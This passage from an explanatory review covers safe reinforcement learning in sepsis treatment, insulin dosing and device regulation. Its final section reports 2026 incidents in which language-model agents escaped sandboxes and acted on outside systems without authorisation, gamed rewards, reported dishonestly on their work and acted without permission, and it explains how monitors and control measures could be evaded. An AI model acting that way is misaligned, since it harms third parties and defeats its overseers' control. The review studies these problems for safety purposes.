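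An average survival estimate can also hide dangerous decisions that a policy makes for a few patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment against which to assess the AI Clinician. The group included three of the original developers and computer scientists from the University of York. With this approach, clinicians can check a policy's recommendations for particular dangerous decisions without estimating how many patients would have survived. They might, to take an invented example, check whether it recommends stopping a vasopressor abruptly while blood pressure is very low. However, they can only find the hazards they have thought of, and a policy that avoids those hazards may still not improve survival.

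### When to start vasopressin

The largest recent study is OVISS, which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Its policy had a narrower task than the AI Clinician. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and each hour the policy decided only whether to add a second one, vasopressin.

The design avoided two criticisms of the AI Clinician by using one-hour periods and a reward that combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, whereas clinicians had given it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital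 were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy.

The researchers calculated that a hidden cause would have to raise both the probability of treatment in line with the policy and the probability of death by about 46% to produce this result by itself. By the same formula, a cause that raised both by about 27% would make the result statistically insignificant. Doctors' judgement of how ill a patient is could easily have an effect of that size. The data also lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control.

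Two other checks, designed to reveal false associations, found none. But the link with survival lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour periods, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or discounted future rewards more heavily. A true effect should not depend much on such choices, although the changes may also have made the policy worse.

Randomised trials are another reason for caution. Following the policy was associated with 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support, but *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this policy's timing, so they don't refute the result, but the difference is what we would expect if confounding explained some of the apparent benefit. *When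 to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports evidence that survival depended on how ill patients were when they started vasopressin, rather than on the exact timing.

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes OVISS as a prospective study in working intensive care units, but OVISS used only existing records.

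*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still relies on such records, evaluating a new algorithm on MIMIC-III because its developers did not test it on live patients. One measure is how often the policy agrees with the clinician. High agreement suggests that the policy avoids extreme doses, but a policy that copied clinicians exactly would score perfectly without improving treatment.

### Testing beside clinicians

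Researchers evaluated the AI Clinician and OVISS by applying each policy to records of treatment that had already ended. In these evaluations, neither policy treated patients, advised their doctors, or ran silently while the doctors worked.

Silent testing would be a cautious next step. The policy receives live data and logs its recommendations, but clinicians don't see them, so a bad recommendation can't affect anyone's treatment. The test can reveal practical failures that don't show up in historical records. In the AI Clinician's data, for example, laboratory results carried the time staff took the sample, so the policy could use results that doctors were still waiting for. The developers delayed the results of slower tests by four hours in the data and found almost no change in the policy's estimated value. In a silent test, the policy would receive results only as they arrived.

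Doctors could also review strange recommendations while the patient was still on the ward, and explain what they had seen that was missing from the policy's inputs. That would help find hidden causes. But a silent test can't show what would have happened if clinicians had followed the policy, so any estimate of survival would still depend on off-policy evaluation.

If the system then gives advice, its effect depends on how doctors respond. They would make treatment safer than the policy alone if they rejected only the bad suggestions, but would add no protection if they trusted every one. The 2018 evaluation didn't measure how doctors respond, because it assumed that the recommended treatment was given 99% of the time. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on this question that used the AI Clinician's dose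 suggestions for 24 patient scenarios.

A randomised trial can measure how the advice affects survival even if researchers don't know every reason doctors treat a patient. If chance decided which of the 1,000 patients in the table received the drug, about half of those who looked ill would receive it. The expected death rates would then be the true ones, 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it. A trial would need about 3,000 patients, split evenly between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%. OVISS used more than three times as many records for its external tests.

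## Insulin dosing from simulator to supervised trial

Insulin dosing suits reinforcement learning better than sepsis treatment does, because doctors can measure the effect of a dose within hours. Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, and too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to coma or death. Between June and October 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai treated 16 patients with the help of a learned dosing policy called RL-DITR. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial and the tests that came before it.

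### Learning doses from hospital records

The researchers used records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and at bedtime. They used these data to train a patient model, which predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy, which chooses doses of 1 to 40 units. The policy learned by trial and error on the patient model, so bad doses during training did not harm real patients.

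Training combined three objectives:

$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term favours recorded doses that led to good glucose levels. The second does the same for doses the policy tried on the patient model. The third penalises the policy for departing from the clinician's dose. If the clinician gave 8 units and the patient model predicts a better result from 14, the third term pulls the policy back towards 8. Wang and colleagues write that this keeps doses within a clinically feasible range. A training penalty makes extreme doses less likely but can't rule them out.

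The reward for each glucose reading b, in milligrams per decilitre, runs from 1 down to −1. Any reading below 70 scores −1. For higher readings, the formula is

$$r(b)=1-\frac{\min\left\{15.5,\ 10\left[1.509\left((\ln b)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2\right\}}{7.75}$$

This version has the brackets in their usual place. The paper's placement would give −1 at every glucose level and is probably a misprint, because the predicted rewards rose and fell with patients' results. In mmol/L, the unit doctors in China use, the reward is 1 at about 6.2, 0 at 10.0, and −1 both from about 12.1 upwards and anywhere below 3.9. A reading of 3.8, which a glass of juice can correct, therefore scores the same as a reading of 1.5, which can cause a coma. The delivery robot's cost function had the same fault, since it counted a broken wrist and a near pass equally.

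The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L on patients held out from training and 2.28 mmol/L on an external test set. These errors are large for a model that has to predict hypoglycaemia. If it predicts 6.0 mmol/L and the true value is 2.13 lower, the patient is already just below the hypoglycaemia threshold of 3.9.

The policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units on the internal test set and 1.20 on the external one, so it had learned to prescribe much as clinicians do. Wang and colleagues also used off-policy evaluation and found that glucose control was best when the actual dose was close to the recommended one. All of this evidence has the same weaknesses as the evidence from the sepsis studies.

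### Comparison with physicians

The researchers next compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on 40 later patients from one of the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, agreed on reference doses and reviewed the plans without knowing whether a physician or RL-DITR had produced them.

| Source of the doses | Average difference from the specialists' dose |
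|---|---|
| Physicians with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |
| Physicians with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Physicians with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 units |

The specialists' ratings of safety and effectiveness put the four in the same order. This is useful evidence that the policy doesn't prescribe absurd doses, but the ratings are still expert opinion, so a policy that copied a bad habit the specialists share would score well.

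At a hospital that had contributed no training data, three experts compared RL-DITR's plans with the treating doctors' plans in 40 cases. They preferred RL-DITR's plan 64.2% of the time, which is 77 of 120 judgements if each expert judged every case. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, the figure was 65.8%. The repeat shows that the experts were consistent, but it adds no new patients. Nobody knows how the 40 patients would have fared on the plan they didn't receive.

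Zhongshan Hospital then connected RL-DITR to its computer system, and endocrinologists reviewed its plans for 20 current patients at the bedside. At first they found about 70% of the plans acceptable. At a second review, after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. That trust may have been justified, but automation bias, the tendency to believe automated advice without checking it, would also raise the adoption rate.

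### Sixteen patients on a ward

In the trial, RL-DITR adjusted the insulin of patients who were already receiving it, for up to five days each. The doctor in charge checked the recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them. Staff measured glucose by finger-prick seven times a day. Patients ate standard meals and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. The researchers excluded, among others, people who had ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), were pregnant or had surgery planned. They describe training the policy before the trial and mention no further learning from the trial patients, so the policy responded to each new reading but did not explore.

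Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations, and glucose control improved:

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Average before meals (mmol/L) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Average after meals (mmol/L) | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

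The averages come from finger-pricks and the percentages from a sensor worn on the body.

The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. Patients' glucose would probably have improved anyway, because in hospital they eat regular meals and doctors attend to their insulin. When the researchers calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that ordinary adjustment by clinicians would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11. Under RL-DITR, it fell by 2.5 from 11.1. This result is consistent with RL-DITR doing as well as clinicians, but gives no reason to think it does better.

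No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help. No patient had very high glucose with ketosis, a build-up of ketones that can lead to ketoacidosis. With no severe events among 16 patients, the bound for failure-free tests shows that the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or 17% per patient, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were one patient in ten, a trial of this size would record no severe events 19% of the time.

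That bound also applies only to the policy under supervision. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, and the trial can't show what those doses would have done. Without supervision, the rate could be much higher.

The monitoring also had a gap overnight, because the seven finger-pricks ran from waking to bedtime. Patients wore continuous glucose sensors, but the researchers left the alarms off and did not use the sensor data to guide treatment. If a patient's glucose had fallen at three in the morning, the sensor would have recorded it without alerting anyone. Turning on the alarms would have made the trial safer with little extra effort, although any treatment they prompted would have made RL-DITR's own effect harder to measure.

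### Why a small trial can still be justified

A trial of 16 patients can detect a common, serious problem before hundreds of people encounter it. How much harm the trial does depends largely on when it stops. The main text of the RL-DITR paper gives no rule for stopping early, but suppose researchers treated patients one at a time and stopped at the first severe event. At most one patient would then have a severe event. If the true rate were 20%, about three of the 16 would have one on average without the rule, and the trial would have only a 3% chance of treating all 16 without a severe event. If the true rate were 1%, that chance would be 85%.

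A first stage without a severe event can then justify a larger one. Sixty patients without a severe event would lower the bound to about 5%, and 300 would lower it to about 1%. Each stage needs its own stopping rule because after the first 16 patients the true rate could still be 17%, and at that rate about ten of the next 60 would have a severe event. As with the robots, safety results for the old policy don't automatically apply to a changed one.

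Staging works for insulin because staff can usually detect low glucose within minutes, if they are measuring it, and correct it with sugar. It would be much harder to defend for decisions whose effects are irreversible or whose harm appears only years later. The trial was also easier to justify because RL-DITR's doses were close to those of experienced doctors. Insulin prescribed by doctors also causes hypoglycaemia, so patients were not giving up a risk-free alternative.

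### Virtual patients

Most reinforcement-learning research on insulin concerns type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, and most of this work has never been tested on patients. Researchers usually use the UVA/Padova simulator, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padua. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the simulator's linked equations for how glucose from meals enters the blood, how injected insulin spreads from under the skin, and how insulin and glucose affect each other. The simulator also models the glucose sensor and the insulin pump, and it includes a set of virtual patients whose responses differ.

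In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing certain insulin controllers before they are tried on people. Good results can therefore support a request to begin a human study, but they don't amount to approval of the controller or show that it works in people.

The simulator's virtual patients match clinical observations as a group, but a developer can't assume that any one of them matches a particular person on a particular day. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a virtual patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L. A policy learns to give 3 units to bring it from 12 to 6 mmol/L. If a real patient has just been for a run, each unit may lower their glucose by 3 mmol/L instead, and the same dose would take them from 12 to 3, which is hypoglycaemia. Researchers can add exercise, illness or a blocked pump to a simulation, but they have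 to decide how often each occurs and how strongly it affects glucose.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because an agent that trains long enough in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal them. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), FDA generally expects developers to design a controller with one patient model and evaluate it with a different, often more detailed one. It also wants them to check a model's predictions against data not used to build it. If they can show that the model is credible for its purpose, FDA says virtual tests may supplement or replace animal or clinical studies.

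Later research has concentrated on safety. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) name safety among the obstacles that have kept such controllers out of the clinic, and propose a controller that combines preventive guidance with later correction. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) pairs a learned policy with model predictive control, an established method that uses a model to plan each dose. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that group averages can hide hypoglycaemia in the most vulnerable virtual patients. Their system limits every dose to a programmed range, and they use reinforcement learning only in an exploratory variant.

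No trial of reinforcement learning for automated insulin delivery in people seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review of systems that don't need patients to announce their meals, describes two that use reinforcement learning. The developers of one tested it on virtual patients.

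The closest evidence from humans concerns other kinds of algorithm. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which patients used a neural-network controller and an established one in random order. Glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the established controller, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. The review suggests that machine learning may at first make proven controllers more efficient instead of replacing them. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which RL-DITR's developers did not run, but the dosing system it tested, for people who inject insulin, used Bayesian statistics.

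### Permission to study and permission to sell

RL-DITR's trial took place in Shanghai with the approval of the hospital's ethics committee. In the United States, a developer who wants to test an unapproved device on people needs an investigational device exemption. If the device could seriously harm participants, as an insulin controller could, both FDA and an ethics committee must approve the study first. The application describes the earlier tests, the patients, the risks and the monitoring. A developer who concludes that an unexpected harmful effect poses an unreasonable risk must stop the affected part of the study within five working days.

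The exemption covers only the study. To sell the device, the developer must apply separately to the FDA, with evidence of safety and effectiveness suited to the type of device. A first trial like RL-DITR's could justify a larger study, but 16 patients without a comparison group would be very weak support for selling an insulin controller.

The exemption rules don't specifically address algorithms that learn during a study. A developer generally needs FDA approval before significantly changing the study plan. If the approved plan describes how the policy will update and within what limits, ordinary updates would probably count as following the plan. Raising the maximum dose or switching to a new learning method would change the plan.

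FDA's closed-loop guidance covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. It covers an insulin pump that sets doses from its own sensor readings, but not RL-DITR as used in the trial, because a doctor confirmed the doses. The guidance isn't binding. FDA intends it mainly for applications to sell a device, but notes that much of it can also support the safety case for a human study.

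Several of FDA's recommendations are fixed protections of the kind that robots need. FDA advises manufacturers to consider limits on each dose, on how fast the dose changes, and on the total amount delivered, including insulin the body has not yet responded to. Suppose a patient may have at most 6 units of insulin active at once. The pump gives 4 units, and half an hour later the patient's glucose has barely changed because insulin takes time to work. If 3.5 units are still active, the pump may add only 2.5, however high the glucose reading is. Without this limit, a controller could keep adding insulin until all of it took effect together.

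The guidance also covers fallback modes. If the sensor comes loose, for example, the device could switch to a preset rate, tell the user why, and let the user take over. FDA asks manufacturers to allow for the time a person needs to respond, and to test whether users become complacent. It points out that automation can hide a patient's deterioration. A device may keep a reading steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds.

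The guidance makes no specific recommendations about the machine-learning parts of a design. FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and the patients who supplied the data, and recommends discussing the design and test plan with the agency. An algorithm that keeps learning therefore needs a test plan agreed with the agency as well as the ordinary protections.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make planned changes to an approved device without a new application for each one. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current advice for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. FDA reviews the plan together with the application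 to sell the device. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally still needs a new application.

FDA explicitly includes devices whose software updates the model automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". For example, a plan might let a pump retrain its policy each week on the user's own readings, with a fixed maximum dose, and require each new version to pass a set of simulated tests before it controls any insulin. If a version failed, the pump would keep the old one. This would be safer than installing every update untested, but the protection depends on how realistic the simulated patients are. It would be much harder to write a plan for a policy that updates after every dose and deliberately tries doses whose effects are uncertain, because the manufacturer would have to show in advance that any policy the procedure produced would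 be acceptably safe.

The FDA also says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. RL-DITR's second comparison with doctors met this standard, but its patient trial took place at a hospital whose records were part of the training data.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between studying a device and selling it. The Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class. The member state must authorise a study of such a device, and an ethics committee can block the study with a negative opinion that is binding under national law. The sponsor must notify the member state of any substantial change to the study and normally wait at least 38 days before making it. For devices on sale, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), as adopted in 2024, lets a high-risk system continue to learn without a new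 conformity assessment if the manufacturer defined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

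## Language-model training runs paused in 2026

An insulin pump can do harm in only a few ways, so its manufacturer can fix a maximum dose. That limit has no obvious equivalent for a language-model agent, a program that uses a model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks on a computer. The agent may run code, edit files and, if its developer allows it, use the internet.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times. A grader, such as a set of tests or another model, scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that serves the same purpose as a robot's simulator. If the model's tools can reach live systems, whether by design or through a flaw in the sandbox, its trial and error becomes real-world exploration.

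In 2026, agents that companies were training or evaluating acted on outside systems without authorisation. The July incident at OpenAI that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened during an evaluation, as did the incidents involving Claude that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported over the following weeks. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September happened during training. An evaluation leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can examine it as it was when it misbehaved. During training, the grader may reward the misbehaviour, which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

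### The pauses and what resumed

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company was also concerned that its upcoming model Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

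Anthropic at first took a different public position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's view that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader, so Anthropic had stopped particular kinds of task rather than all training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for better monitoring.

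On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to search its systems for ways out and fixed the flaws they found.

By mid-November, OpenAI's policy was to train its most advanced ("frontier") models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. By then, Anthropic had announced a six-week delay in new models' pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας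 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

### Conditions for continuing

In August, OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen three safeguards: monitoring of what agents do, security measures that limit what they can reach, and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, not only at the end.

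Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for an hour. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output within 35 seconds of a command, so most of the possible delay now comes from noticing the problem and deciding to stop.

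Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, much like a robot's safety filter. If a language model loses reward during training whenever the classifier catches it, it might learn to avoid detection rather than the behaviour itself. Robot filters usually don't have this problem, because a robot can't disguise its distance from a wall. Anthropic modified the training version of the classifier to remove the incentive to evade detection.

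To test its models' alignment, OpenAI gave them very hard security tasks in a simulation where attacking the surrounding systems was a tempting way to cheat. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, whereas Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the tests can't rule out rare failures, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

Such evidence also does not carry over to the next model. Within a month of Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company did so because the new model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause,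 but it shows how a new policy can lose a safety property that its predecessor seemed to have.

Anthropic's research suggests that flawed training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated to earn reward (reward hacking). In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not behave as badly. Ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a normal run. But when Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged problems in over 10% of those in use, and a secure sandbox would not have corrected what models learned from them.

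### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI companies use safety cases both when developing a system and when releasing it.

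OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, applies the idea to training runs. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines don't cover use of the finished model by employees or the public.

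The technical argument has three parts:

| Part of the case | What the developer has to support | Proposed evidence and measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt something harmful | Reviews of training tasks by people and agents; graders that penalise cheating; stress tests; limits on how often the model may recognise that it is in a test |
| Containment | An attempt would not get out of the sandbox | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, and on every service the model can touch, by versions of the model taken from training |
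| Monitoring | Staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time | Live monitoring that misses very little; alerts that can pause a run automatically; records that nobody can alter |

OpenAI also recommends that automated graders have no access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If graders could reward or punish that reasoning, the model might learn to hide its intentions from the monitors. Developers can break this rule by accident. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its runs to train on the chain of thought.

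Several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

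### How a safety case differs from a guarantee

A safety case for a training run can state the period of a guarantee, but the other three parts (the condition, the probability and the assumptions) are much harder to supply.

The condition would need a cost function, and nobody has agreed on one for general-purpose agents. The delivery robot's cost function measured harm poorly, but anyone could calculate it. For a computer agent, downloading a file may be ordinary work with permission and an intrusion without it. Deleting 1,000 files may tidy up a test folder or destroy a company's records. Developers also disagree about what to count. Thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. If safeguards block 99 attempts and miss one, the cost is 100 by that definition and 1 if only successful attempts count.

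People could teach the agent a cost function through examples, as Ray and colleagues suggested for safe exploration in general, but the agent may learn to keep the measured cost low without becoming safer. In February, Anthropic found that a model in training was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training to remove this and another unwanted behavior.

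The set of possible actions is also far too large to certify one by one. SafeOpt chose among 10,000 pairs of gains for its drone. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens. SafeOpt also relied on similar settings having similar effects, but changing one character in a command can make it delete a different folder. A slope limit would be meaningless without a measure of distance that puts commands with similar consequences close together.

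A guarantee also requires knowing in advance somewhere safe to start, as the race car's fallback policy showed. For a language-model agent, this would be the sandbox. But OpenAI's own tests before the October restart found weaknesses that let agents leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed them and reported that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that no such route exists.

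Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying its operating conditions. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. For example, an agent that leaves its sandbox is no longer operating under the conditions its safety case covered.

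The probability that all the safeguards fail together is also hard to calculate without a model of how they fail. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each fail once in 100 cases. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. But a model that is misaligned enough to attempt an escape may also be good at deceiving its monitors. If monitoring fails half the time in those cases, all three fail together once in 20,000 cases, fifty times as often.

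Cutting off the model's internet access is the closest OpenAI has come to the fixed limits that protect people from factory robots. If the isolation works, it restricts the model regardless of what it is trying to do. But it postpones part of the problem, because the model first encounters live systems when employees start using it.

### Proceeding in smaller steps

While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI conducted smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A good argument for this approach is that researchers can't learn everything about a new model without running it, and a small, closely monitored run exposes outsiders to less risk than a large one. Doctors try a treatment on a few patients before many for the same reason.

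But a trial with 16 patients can harm at most 16 patients, while a single agent with internet access could affect many organisations. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Small runs are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. Suppose a large run will include 10 million attempts at tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of escapes in that run is no more than one, a developer would need about 30 million attempts without an escape under an unchanged policy, which is three times the size of the run.

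Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, objects to the idea of minimising incidents. In his view, a company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and the difficulty of giving that guarantee is the company's problem. Thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. This distinction is sensible, and damage that OpenAI could pay for resembles the case of the advertising platform, which could compensate its customers. To rely on the distinction, though, OpenAI would have to show that the damage has an upper limit, which again depends on the sandbox.

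Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects such cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under pressure to continue, and so to legitimise companies' decisions to proceed dangerously. He mainly criticises safety cases for releasing models, and adds that checking only at release may be too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the timing by requiring a case before training continues, but a convincing argument is still lacking.

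### Developers judging their own case

All the reviewers named in OpenAI's September guidelines work for the company whose run they could stop. Their veto is valuable, but using it delays a product while competitors continue. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as costly and said it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Companies have also missed serious problems in their own systems. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest of the company's evaluation incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

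METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

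On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

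Assessors also need a standard to judge against. OpenAI hopes that international standards will provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The UK's AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself, and it offers to help establish best practice without seeking to impose requirements.

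Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They don't specify who would enforce this. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and that the company's chief scientist concedes perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, a skill that companies train largely through reinforcement learning.
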